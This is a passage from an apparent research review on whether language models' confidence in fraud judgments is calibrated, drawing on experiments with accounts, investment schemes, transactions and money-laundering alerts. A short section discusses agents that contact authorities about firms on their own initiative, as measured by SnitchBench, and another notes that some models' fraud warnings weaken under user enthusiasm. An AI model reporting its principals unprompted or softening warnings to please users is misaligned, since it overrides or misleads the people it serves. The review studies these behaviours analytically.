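These results show how well models separate suspicious cases from innocent ones, and without that ability a stated probability is of little use. But they can't show whether answers given with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time. When a model answers "yes" to whether there is an error, the probability behind that answer may be anywhere from just over 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. A strong warning may reflect the size of a possible loss as much as the chance of fraud. Sánchez collected stated confidence on questions about financial documents, but the questions were about facts in the documents, not judgments of anyone's conduct.

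### Company accounts with one altered figure

Panda took the annual accounts of 43 large American companies from their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Each set included a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement. In some copies, Panda changed a single figure, sometimes by as little as 0.5 percent. Fourteen models each judged 43 unaltered sets and 62 altered ones.

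| Model | Unaltered accounts flagged | Altered accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5; MiniMax M2.5; DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% |

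Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95 percent of the unaltered accounts. Seven of those nine flagged every set of accounts, altered or not, so their answers gave no information about which accounts had an error. Llama 4 Scout flagged altered accounts only slightly more often than unaltered ones, so its answers gave very little information.

The prompt probably caused much of this. It gave the models a checklist of sums, such as whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory add up to total current assets. In real accounts they usually don't, because current assets also include items such as prepaid expenses, which Panda's simplified accounts left out. In Cisco's unaltered accounts, the three items added up to $18.2 billion, while total current assets were $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 did the sum correctly but reported the difference as an error. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, the arithmetic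 was correct and the gap was harmless.

An ordinary program that applies such a checklist literally produces the same result. Panda wrote a program that checked 15 relationships known to hold exactly in the unaltered accounts. It raised no false alarms but found only about half the errors. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, including sums with missing items, it found every error but also flagged every unaltered set.

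Panda also wrote a prompt warning that the visible items may be only part of a total, but reports no results for it, so it is unclear how many false alarms it would prevent. The checklist can't be the only cause of false alarms for every model, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything under two other prompts that didn't contain it.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is partly an artifact of how Panda altered the figures. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5 percent gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise report whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79 percent of the errors, still with no false alarms. But the test included only 43 unaltered sets of accounts, so the model's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 percent. Two later Claude models flagged every set, so a good result for one version is weak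 evidence of how the next will perform.

Panda calls these results a problem of calibration, but there the word refers to a model's willingness to flag accounts. The prompt asked for a yes or no, the location of the error and an explanation, and it did not ask for a confidence. A model that flags everything can still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. If GPT-5.5 had stated 59 percent confidence with every flag, its confidence would have matched its accuracy, because 62 of the 105 sets did contain an error. If it had stated 95 percent, it would have been overconfident by 36 points. (Among real filings, where errors are much rarer, the right number would be far lower.)

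This single-author preprint also tests whether the numbers agree, not whether anyone committed fraud. Panda points out that real misstatements often involve several coordinated changes, such as inflating revenue and adjusting costs to keep the profit margin plausible. Someone who invents a sale on credit can add the same amount to revenue and to the money customers owe, and the totals will still agree. A model could therefore do well on this test but miss a careful fraud, and it could also find a typing error that is no evidence of dishonesty.

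### Warnings about investment schemes

Models recognized innocent cases much more reliably when Powdthavee described investments to them in words. Of the twelve descriptions, three were of ordinary legitimate investments, such as an S&P 500 index fund, three were of risky but legitimate ones, and six followed known patterns of fraud. In 3,360 conversations with seven models, a user asked whether the investment was legitimate, what its main risks were and whether to go ahead. GPT-4o rated the warning in each reply from 0 to 5 and recorded whether the reply endorsed the investment. For comparison, 1,201 American adults gave advice on the same descriptions.

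| Type of investment | Endorsed by models | Endorsed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and legitimate | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Risky but legitimate | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Follows a pattern of fraud | 0% | 13–14% |

The models endorsed every type of investment less often than people did, so a general reluctance to endorse partly explains why they endorsed no fraudulent ones. Their warnings are better evidence that they could tell the types apart, because average warning strength was close to 0 for ordinary investments and about 4.6 for fraudulent ones. The human participants were mostly well informed about finance but were not professional advisers, so the experiment doesn't show how models compare with experts.

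The endorsement figures also depend on who judges the replies. Powdthavee later had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudge 250 of the replies that GPT-4o had judged. The two models always agreed on whether a reply contained a warning, but GPT-4o found an endorsement in 3.2 percent of the replies and Claude in 20 percent. Only 22 of the 250 replies concerned ordinary investments, so at least 28 of Claude's 50 endorsements were of risky or fraudulent ones. Some of those replies came after the user had argued for investing, but a different judge could still raise the zero in the table.

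Most of the descriptions made the fraud obvious. One fund claimed returns of 40 percent a year without a single losing month. A cryptocurrency platform with anonymous operators promised 15 percent a month, which compounds to about 435 percent a year. The models gave weaker warnings about two subtler schemes. One was a fund that had a secret strategy and an obscure auditor and had returned 12 percent a year for nine years, including during the 2008 financial crisis. The other was a currency-trading firm with audited returns averaging 18 percent and one losing year in six. Gemini 2.5 Flash's warnings weakened the most on these two schemes.

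Weaker warnings are reasonable when the signs of fraud are weaker. For the two subtler schemes, Powdthavee counts caution as the right response and does not require a confident verdict of fraud. Both schemes are invented, so there is no fact about whether the currency-trading firm, for example, is fraudulent, and nobody could have scored a model's probability of fraud if it had given one.

Warning strength can't substitute for a probability of fraud, because an investment can deserve a warning without being fraudulent. On three risky but legitimate investments, including a heavily indebted property fund that had once lost 60 percent of its value, Claude Sonnet 4.5's warnings averaged 3.60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 1.93. The two models may have judged the risk differently while both judging fraud unlikely.

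Warnings also changed when the user added little or no evidence about the scheme. After the first reply, the user expressed enthusiasm, claimed to have done research, or mentioned a friend who was happy with a similar investment. GPT-4o mini's warnings about the fraudulent schemes then weakened by 2.33 points on average, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. In a separate check with four of the models, an instruction to be encouraging and match the user's enthusiasm weakened warnings by an average of 0.44 points. A user's enthusiasm should barely change a calibrated probability of fraud. But the user never asked for a probability, so these results can't show whether the models' estimates changed or only their tone.

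The descriptions included much of the context that Panda's accounts lacked. The index fund's description mentioned SEC registration, a tiny fee and the right to withdraw at any time, while the fraudulent schemes had unregistered managers or restrictions on withdrawals. Every gap in Panda's accounts had an innocent explanation that the models couldn't see, and the checklist directed their attention to the gaps. The two experiments used mostly different models and asked different questions, so the missing context may not be the only reason the results differed. An agent reviewing a firm's files will often be in a situation more like the Panda experiment, with incomplete records and an instruction to look for problems.

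### Scores for transactions and alerts

Tan and colleagues had language models score transactions from 1, for the lowest probability of fraud, to 5, for the highest, and counted a score of 4 or 5 as a verdict of fraud. They tested six open-weight models on four public datasets, using 8,000 transactions from each and keeping the original share of frauds.

Without further help, the models did about as well as guessing. Their Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts, was between −0.05 and 0.09 for every model on every dataset. Tan and colleagues then gave the models only the ten most informative features of each transaction, along with 20 similar past transactions labeled as fraudulent or not. The table below shows how this affected Gemma 3 12B.

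| Dataset | Frauds scored 4 or 5, without examples | Frauds scored 4 or 5, with examples | High scores that were frauds, without examples | High scores that were frauds, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | 7% | 93% | under 1% | 68% |
| CCFRAUD | 97% | 59% | 7% | 60% |
| IEEE-CIS | 1% | 59% | 1% | 59% |
| PaySim | 100% | 85% | under 1% | 61% |

Without examples, the same model gave high scores to nearly all the frauds in two datasets and to hardly any in the other two, so no general correction for scoring too high or too low would have worked on all four. On CCFRAUD, a score of 4 or 5 meant a 7 percent chance of fraud without examples and a 60 percent chance with them, so the score alone was not enough to tell how likely fraud was.

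The examples helped partly because the models could copy their labels. PaySim's test set contained only 13 frauds. For 11 of them, all the transactions retrieved as examples were fraudulent, and for the other two, none were. Every model given examples caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85 percent), the same number it would have caught by copying the examples' labels. TabM, a neural network designed for tabular data, still had a higher correlation than any language model on all four datasets.

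Tan and colleagues also asked three models for a plain yes or no. The scores led to better verdicts than the yes-or-no answers in 10 of 12 comparisons. The researchers think scoring lets a model express uncertainty that a yes or no would hide. This is plausible, but they turned each score back into a yes or no at a fixed cutoff, so the improvement may simply come from a better cutoff. To test the scores themselves, they needed to report how often fraud occurred at each of the five levels.

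Torres and colleagues built a system to review the money-laundering alerts that banks' monitoring software produces in large numbers, most of them false. For each alert, the system retrieves relevant records and policies, and a language model recommends dismissing it, monitoring the customer or escalating the case. The model must also state its confidence, which is the kind of number an alarm rule needs, and list the evidence that supports its recommendation, contradicts it or is missing. The researchers describe this confidence as calibrated, but none of the ten measures they report tests calibration.

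When the language model worked without retrieval, 31 percent of the alerts it escalated were suspicious, compared with 53 percent for the full system. If the full system were calibrated, its stated confidence in its escalations would therefore have averaged 53 percent. If it had stated 90 percent, as models often do on other questions, it would have been overconfident by 37 points.

The same study also tested how the model responded when an important piece of evidence it had cited was removed. The model stopped citing that evidence and adjusted its explanation or decision 39 percent of the time without retrieval and 76 percent of the time with the full system. If a model's verdict doesn't respond when its main evidence is removed, its stated confidence is unlikely to respond to evidence either.

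The money-laundering results come from simulated data, and Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used. Their treatment of ambiguous alerts also complicates testing calibration. The public data mostly label alerts as suspicious or not, so the researchers allow borderline cases to be labeled "monitor" based on a score. The reference answer for these cases therefore depends on another model's score or a chosen threshold, and matching it would not show that a stated probability was right.

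### Agents that report wrongdoing

Experiments on reporting, such as SnitchBench, measure whether an agent contacts the authorities. That depends on how likely the agent thinks wrongdoing is, but also on how bad it considers a false accusation, what its instructions allow and whether it has a tool for sending email. If two agents both put the probability of wrongdoing at 90 percent, one with a reporting threshold of 80 percent would report it and one with a threshold of 95 percent would not.

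How often an agent reports wrongdoing depends partly on whether it thinks reporting is its job, so the reporting rate doesn't measure how probable it thinks wrongdoing is. An agent that reports a firm in 30 of 100 runs may have been almost certain of wrongdoing in all 100 but decided in most of them that reporting was not its job. A high reporting rate when the evidence is strong is also a poor guide to what the agent would do if it found only a few payments without invoices.

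Researchers could adapt such experiments to test a 95 percent rule. They would have to ask the agent for its probability before it acts and include many innocent firms whose files look suspicious. They could then count how often the agent was right when it stated 95 percent, whether or not it sent the email.

### Why fraud judgments are hard to score

Researchers who collect stated probabilities of fraud still have to find out which firms committed it. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and accounts rarely contain direct evidence of one. Two firms may overstate their sales by the same $5 million, one because a clerk entered an order twice and the other because a director wanted to mislead investors. The probability of fraud in the accounts is therefore

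$$P(\text{fraud}) = P(\text{misstated}) \times P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{misstated}).$$

If an agent is 95 percent sure that the accounts are misstated, and 40 percent of such misstatements are deliberate, the probability of fraud is 38 percent. An agent that reported 95 percent as its probability of fraud would be overconfident by 57 points, even if it were perfectly calibrated about misstatements. A test like Panda's would not reveal this mistake, because it covers only errors.

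Tan and colleagues note that what counts as fraud varies between institutions, products and regions, and even accountants who agree on the facts may disagree about the label. An agent calibrated on one bank's records could therefore be miscalibrated at another, even if it reads every transaction correctly.

Missing innocent explanations make it hard to know how much a suspicious fact should count. By Bayes' rule, evidence $E$ changes the odds of fraud according to how much more common it is among fraudulent firms than among honest ones:

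$$\frac{P(\text{fraud} \mid E)}{P(\text{honest} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{fraud})}{P(E \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose a firm has a 20 percent chance of being fraudulent before the agent notices large payments to a consultancy without invoices, and every fraudulent firm's file would show such payments. If half of all honest firms' files would also show them, perhaps because the invoices are in another system, the odds of fraud double and the probability rises to 33 percent. If the agent assumes that only one honest file in 50 would show them, it arrives at 93 percent. The agent has read the file and calculated correctly, but its estimate is about 60 points too high because it underestimated how often honest firms have messy records. GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake with Cisco's accounts, where the gap it found was normal for simplified statements.

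Researchers can't detect this kind of overconfidence by testing only on proven frauds, because that sample contains no honest firms. They also need honest firms with suspicious-looking files, in roughly the proportion the agent will encounter. Such files are hard to collect because someone has to establish that each firm was honest.

Outcomes are known mainly for cases that someone investigated. Suppose an agent assigns a 90 percent probability of fraud to each of 100 firms. Investigators look into 40 of them and find fraud at 36, so the agent seems perfectly calibrated on the investigated firms. But investigators tend to choose the cases where fraud looks most likely, so fraud may be less common among the other 60 firms. If only 30 of those are fraudulent, the total is 66 in 100, and the agent was overconfident by 24 percentage points.

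The investigated cases alone leave a wide range of possibilities. If investigators examine a share $r$ of the firms and find fraud at a share $c$ of those, the true share of frauds among all the firms is somewhere between

$$rc \quad \text{and} \quad rc + (1-r),$$

depending on how many of the remaining firms are fraudulent. In the example, that is anywhere from 36 to 96 percent, even if the investigators never make a mistake. Counting every firm without a proven fraud as honest would produce the lower figure and make the agent look overconfident by 54 points. The problem is worse for firms that the agent clears, since an answer of "no fraud" gives nobody a reason to investigate.

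Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by creating the wrongdoing themselves, as Panda did by altering figures and as simulators do by generating laundering patterns. They then know the answer in every case, but the cases reflect their own ideas of what fraud looks like. With real firms, investigators could examine a random sample of those the agent judged, including those it cleared, without being told its verdicts. Random sampling would remove the bias from choosing promising cases, but investigators would still classify a fraudulent firm as honest if the fraud was hidden too well for them to find.

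## Whether calibration on one task predicts calibration on another

A model that is well calibrated on trivia questions may be badly calibrated on judgments about fraud. Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, and these two sets differ in nearly every respect that affects calibration.

Fraud cases may be harder, and overconfidence tends to grow as accuracy falls (the hard-easy effect). A model calibrated at 66 percent accuracy would be overconfident by 11 points at 40 percent accuracy, based on the line fitted to the LifeEval results.

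Trivia tests also measure a different quantity, the model's confidence in its answer, whereas an alarm rule needs the probability of fraud. A trivia answer depends on what the model remembers from training, but a verdict of fraud depends on a file that may have gaps. Such gaps probably helped cause the false alarms on clean accounts in Panda's test. Trivia answers can also be checked against an answer key, while a suspicion of fraud may never be confirmed or ruled out.

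The remaining difference is prevalence. Its effect is large, and under two assumptions it is possible to calculate it exactly.

### What a lower prevalence does to 90 percent

Suppose a test contains 500 fraudulent firms and 500 honest ones, and a model states a 90 percent probability of fraud for 225 of the fraudulent firms and 25 of the honest ones. The model is calibrated at that level because 90 percent of those 250 firms are fraudulent. It gave this estimate for 45 percent of the fraudulent firms and 5 percent of the honest ones, so the likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 9.

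Now the same model reviews 10,000 ordinary firms, of which 1 percent are fraudulent. It states 90 percent confidence that a firm is fraudulent for 45 of the 100 fraudulent firms and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 45 of these 540 firms, or 8.3 percent, are fraudulent.

In general, if a stated probability $p$ is calibrated where the prevalence is $f$, the matching probability $p'$ where the prevalence is $f'$ follows from Bayes' rule:

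$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{f'/(1-f')}{f/(1-f)}$$

| Stated probability, calibrated where half are fraud | Likelihood ratio | Share that are fraud at 10% prevalence | Share that are fraud at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 30.8% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 67.9% | 16.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 91.7% | 50% |

Where 1 percent of firms are fraudulent, 95 percent confidence that a firm is fraudulent requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99, or 1,881. In the balanced test, that ratio corresponds to a stated probability of 99.95 percent. A model that uses only a few round numbers can't express this probability, and an evaluator would find it very hard to check, since a calibrated model would be wrong about once in 1,900 such judgments.

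The calculation assumes that in both populations the model gives a 90 percent probability of fraud to 45 percent of fraudulent firms and 5 percent of honest ones, but this may not be true. If the people who built the test chose honest firms with suspicious files, ordinary honest firms might get 90 percent much less often. If only 0.5 percent of them did, nearly half of the firms given 90 percent would be fraudulent. If ordinary firms keep messier records than those in the test, the fraudulent share would be below 8.3 percent.

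The calculation also assumes that the model hasn't already adjusted for the lower prevalence. If someone tells the model that fraud is rare and it lowers its probability estimates, applying the formula afterward would count the rarity twice.

### Borrowing a correction from another task

The most direct test of transfer is in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), which fitted a correction to a model's stated confidence on one task and applied it to another. Given a question and a reference answer, each model judged how correct a small language model's answer was on a scale from 0 to 1.

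The researchers used eight tasks, including school mathematics, exam questions, dialogue summaries and computer code, with 40 answers to judge in each. For each of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks, they fitted corrections on 24 answers from one task and tested them on 24 answers from the other. Doing this for eight small open-weight judges gave 448 transfers. Further runs with other judges, and with a different model writing the answers, brought the total to 1,176.

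The two main corrections were temperature scaling and Platt scaling, and only Platt scaling can shift all the numbers up or down. The table gives the results for the 448 main transfers. A transfer counts as worse if the correction raised the Brier score above that of the uncorrected numbers.

| Correction | Fitted on | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
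| Platt scaling | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, then adjusted for prevalence | One other task | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | The seven other tasks together | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Borrowed corrections helped more often than they harmed, but the uncorrected numbers were so bad that improving on them was easy. Stating 50 percent for every answer would have scored 0.25, and only one correction did better, by very little. Most of the gain therefore came from pulling extreme numbers toward the middle.

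Platt scaling probably transferred worse because it also fits the share of right answers on the old task. In a fifth of the fits, the corrected confidence hardly depended on the judge's original number and was always close to that share. If the share was 10 percent on the old task and 80 percent on the new one, the Brier score would be about 0.65. Temperature scaling can't carry over this error because it leaves a confidence of 50 percent unchanged.

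The prevalence adjustment uses the same reasoning as the previous calculation. It estimates the share of right answers on the new task from the judge's numbers alone and shifts the probabilities to match. On artificial data in which only this share differed, it improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On the real tasks it did more harm than any other method. Afrin and Shihab conclude that real tasks differ in more than prevalence, but the adjustment may also have done harm because it used only 16 numbers from each new task. Applying the formula to a fraud detector could likewise make its probabilities less accurate.

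For better judges, Platt scaling fitted on another task was worse than leaving their stated confidence uncorrected. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a Brier score of 0.299, and this correction made 55 percent of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task improved it by the same amount and harmed none of the 56 transfers. The Claude result comes from one commercial model and small samples, but a correction can do more harm when the original confidence numbers are fairly good.

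The experiment was easier than judging fraud in one respect, because every judge was given the reference answer. The prompt asked how correct an answer was, so a score of 0.5 may have represented a half-right answer rather than a 50 percent chance that the answer was right. Two of the tasks also had unreliable labels. Summaries, for example, counted as right if they shared enough wording with a reference summary, and a small language model decided many of the borderline cases.

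### Similar accuracy is not enough

Having a similar share of right answers on two tasks was a poor guide to whether a correction from one would work on the other. The correlation between the difference in that share and the effect of Platt scaling on the Brier score was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When another model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09.

Afrin and Shihab explain why with an example. Suppose that on both trivia and fraud, a model states 25 percent confidence for half its judgments and 75 percent for the other half. On trivia, 25 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second are right. On fraud, these rates are reversed. Accuracy and mean confidence are both 50 percent on each task, but the model is perfectly calibrated on trivia and off by 50 points on every fraud judgment.

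A difference in accuracy does reveal something if mean confidence fails to follow it. The average calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{calibration error} \geq |\,\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\,|$$

A model might be right 80 percent of the time on trivia, with a mean confidence of 80 percent, but right only 50 percent of the time on fraud, with a mean confidence of 60 percent. Its calibration error on fraud would then be at least 10 points. If its mean confidence on fraud had also fallen to 50 percent, the drop in accuracy would not show that it was miscalibrated.

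The researchers turned this bound into a formal test for rejecting a borrowed correction. With 1,024 known answers from each task, the test rejected only 13 percent of the corrections that exceeded the permitted error, and with 256 or fewer it rejected none. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on 16 answers from the new task did predict the error after correction, for both sets of answers.

That predictor requires known outcomes, and the researchers also prove that nothing can fully replace those outcomes. For example, a large number of files being checked for fraud might look identical to the model. Suppose 25 percent of them are fraudulent in one possible world and 75 percent in another. The model must give the same number in both worlds because the files look the same, so in one of them it will be off by at least 25 points. Avoiding this error requires either some cases with known outcomes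 or an assumption about how the new cases resemble old ones.

### The same question asked in another way

A correction can fail even when the questions and answers stay the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested all 20 combinations of five open-weight models and four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability while changing only the text before it.

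The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. The AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the order of the answers changed too. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was better than token probability after the bare question but worse than token probability after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change of prompt also changed which method had the lower ECE, by margins too large to be explained by chance.

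Kim and Kang then fitted a correction in one context and applied it to the same answers in the other. In all 20 combinations, the transferred correction performed worse than one fitted in the context where it was applied. The Brier score was higher by 0.049 to 0.149 on average, depending on the method and the direction of the transfer.

These results concern token probabilities, and stated confidence may be less sensitive to the prompt. When Afrin and Shihab reworded their request for a number in two ways without changing its meaning, the average effect of the main corrections changed by no more than about 0.03. The rewording had more effect on whether the judges gave a usable number, with failure rates between 1.8 and 10.7 percent.

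Stated confidence depends on an answer's wording. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked the models how likely it was to be right, the models gave the usual form of a correct trivia answer 11 points more confidence than an accepted alternative form. A fraud verdict, such as "the directors committed fraud" or "revenue appears to be overstated", can be worded in many more ways than the name of a city, and a correction fitted on one wording may not work for another.

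### A general sense of difficulty

Models plausibly have some ability to estimate uncertainty that extends beyond a single task. The large base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested were well calibrated on exam questions from many subjects. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, its calibration also improved on other kinds of questions.

A model's sense of whether it can answer a question could be knowledge of its own abilities, or only an impression of how hard the question is for language models in general. This difference matters for whether calibration transfers between tasks. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate the two possibilities with 20 models and six sets of questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could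 answer a question, then checked whether it did.

If models can accurately predict their own success, then when one model predicts that it will succeed and another predicts that it will fail, the first should usually do better. Moran and Whiting measured this tendency with a correlation that is 0 if the tendency is absent and 1 if it is perfect. The correlation averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. This small effect disappeared when they compared models with similar overall accuracy.

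The one exception was an easier set of mathematics problems, which reasoning models often solved while estimating whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge. Confidence formed this way may be more useful to a user, though, since an agent that has worked through a file can base its stated confidence on that work.

They also compared two ways of predicting whether a given model would be right: asking that model 20 times, and averaging single answers from all the models. The average was the better predictor in six of seven comparisons and practically tied in the seventh. On general-knowledge questions, for example, it predicted whether Claude 3 Haiku would be right with an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.622 for Haiku's own answers. Averaging many different models also removes some noise, so this doesn't prove that a model's answers contain no information specific to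 that model, but it does suggest that most of the information they contain is common to all the models.

This shared sense of difficulty was most accurate for the easiest and hardest questions. On general knowledge, the correlation between how hard questions seemed to the models and how hard they were was 0.591 across all questions, but 0.230 among those that divided the models. On the easier mathematics set, the same restriction lowered it from 0.209 to zero. Some of the drop is inevitable, because removing the easiest and hardest questions from any sample lowers a correlation. Still, the cases an accountant would send to an agent for a second opinion are unlikely to be extreme.

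Confidence that reflects only how hard a question is can produce excellent calibration scores. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. The chance of a right answer varied evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. Confidence was set equal to that chance, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same number. This gave an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. An agent whose confidence worked this way would give a file the same number whether its verdict was "fraud" or "no fraud".

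Real models come fairly close to this on some questions. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for the correct answer than for a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Both answers got the same confidence in 46 percent of the pairs, and the wrong answer got higher confidence in 22 percent. The models did reject absurd answers, giving them an average confidence of 18 percent.

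A good calibration score on trivia may mainly show that a model can tell obscure trivia from well-known facts. The cues it uses to do this, such as how rare a name is, would help little in judging whether a bookkeeper was careless or dishonest.

### What is likely to carry over

A change in prevalence alone should not affect how well a model ranks cases, because AUROC compares a random fraudulent firm with a random honest one, regardless of how many there are of each. But when the task changed in Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, a judge's AUROC differed by 0.117 on average between two tasks. The average AUROC was 0.611, and chance is 0.5, so the typical difference was about as large as the judges' average advantage over chance, though samples of this size would produce part of it by accident. More encouragingly, GPT-5-mini ranked texts about equally well on offensiveness and hate speech,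 even though its calibration on the two was very different.

Moderate evidence suggests that the direction of error carries over between tasks. Applying a temperature fitted on another task made calibration worse in only 13 percent of transfers, which would be unlikely if judges that stated extreme numbers on one task were too cautious on the next. Moran and Whiting also found that models which often said yes on one set of questions tended to do so on others, with a median correlation of about 0.5. But that figure covers only two sets of questions, and four of its ten comparisons are between different requests about the same set. A high rate of yes answers also indicates overconfidence only if accuracy is lower than that rate. Differences in difficulty can reverse the direction of error, as with Claude Sonnet 4, which was overconfident on HaluEval but underconfident on SAT reading.

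The evidence is weakest that the absolute level of confidence carries over from one task to another. A correction can make answers stated with 95 percent confidence right about 95 percent of the time, but the good results, such as those for Llama 3.3 on SimpleQA and GPT-5-nano on social-science texts, come from corrections fitted on the same kind of question they were tested on. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, fitting their corrections on 1,000 four-option factual questions and applying them to another 1,000 from the same source.

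Their work also shows a problem with rules that an agent applies to itself. They told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than a certain percentage sure, and varied the percentage. When its corrected token probability was 80 percent, it declined to answer half the time at a threshold of only about 46 percent. Other models weighed their confidence against the threshold differently, and Gemma 3 27B mostly ignored the instruction until the researchers reworded it. When an agent compares its confidence with a threshold internally, a developer can't correct that confidence before it is used, as they could if the agent wrote it down.

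Fitting a correction for fraud takes more cases than the transfer experiments might suggest. In Afrin and Shihab's test, 16 known answers were enough to improve most of the judges' numbers, but both right and wrong answers were usually easy to find. If 1 percent of firms commit fraud, a random sample of 16 firms would contain no fraud about 85 percent of the time.
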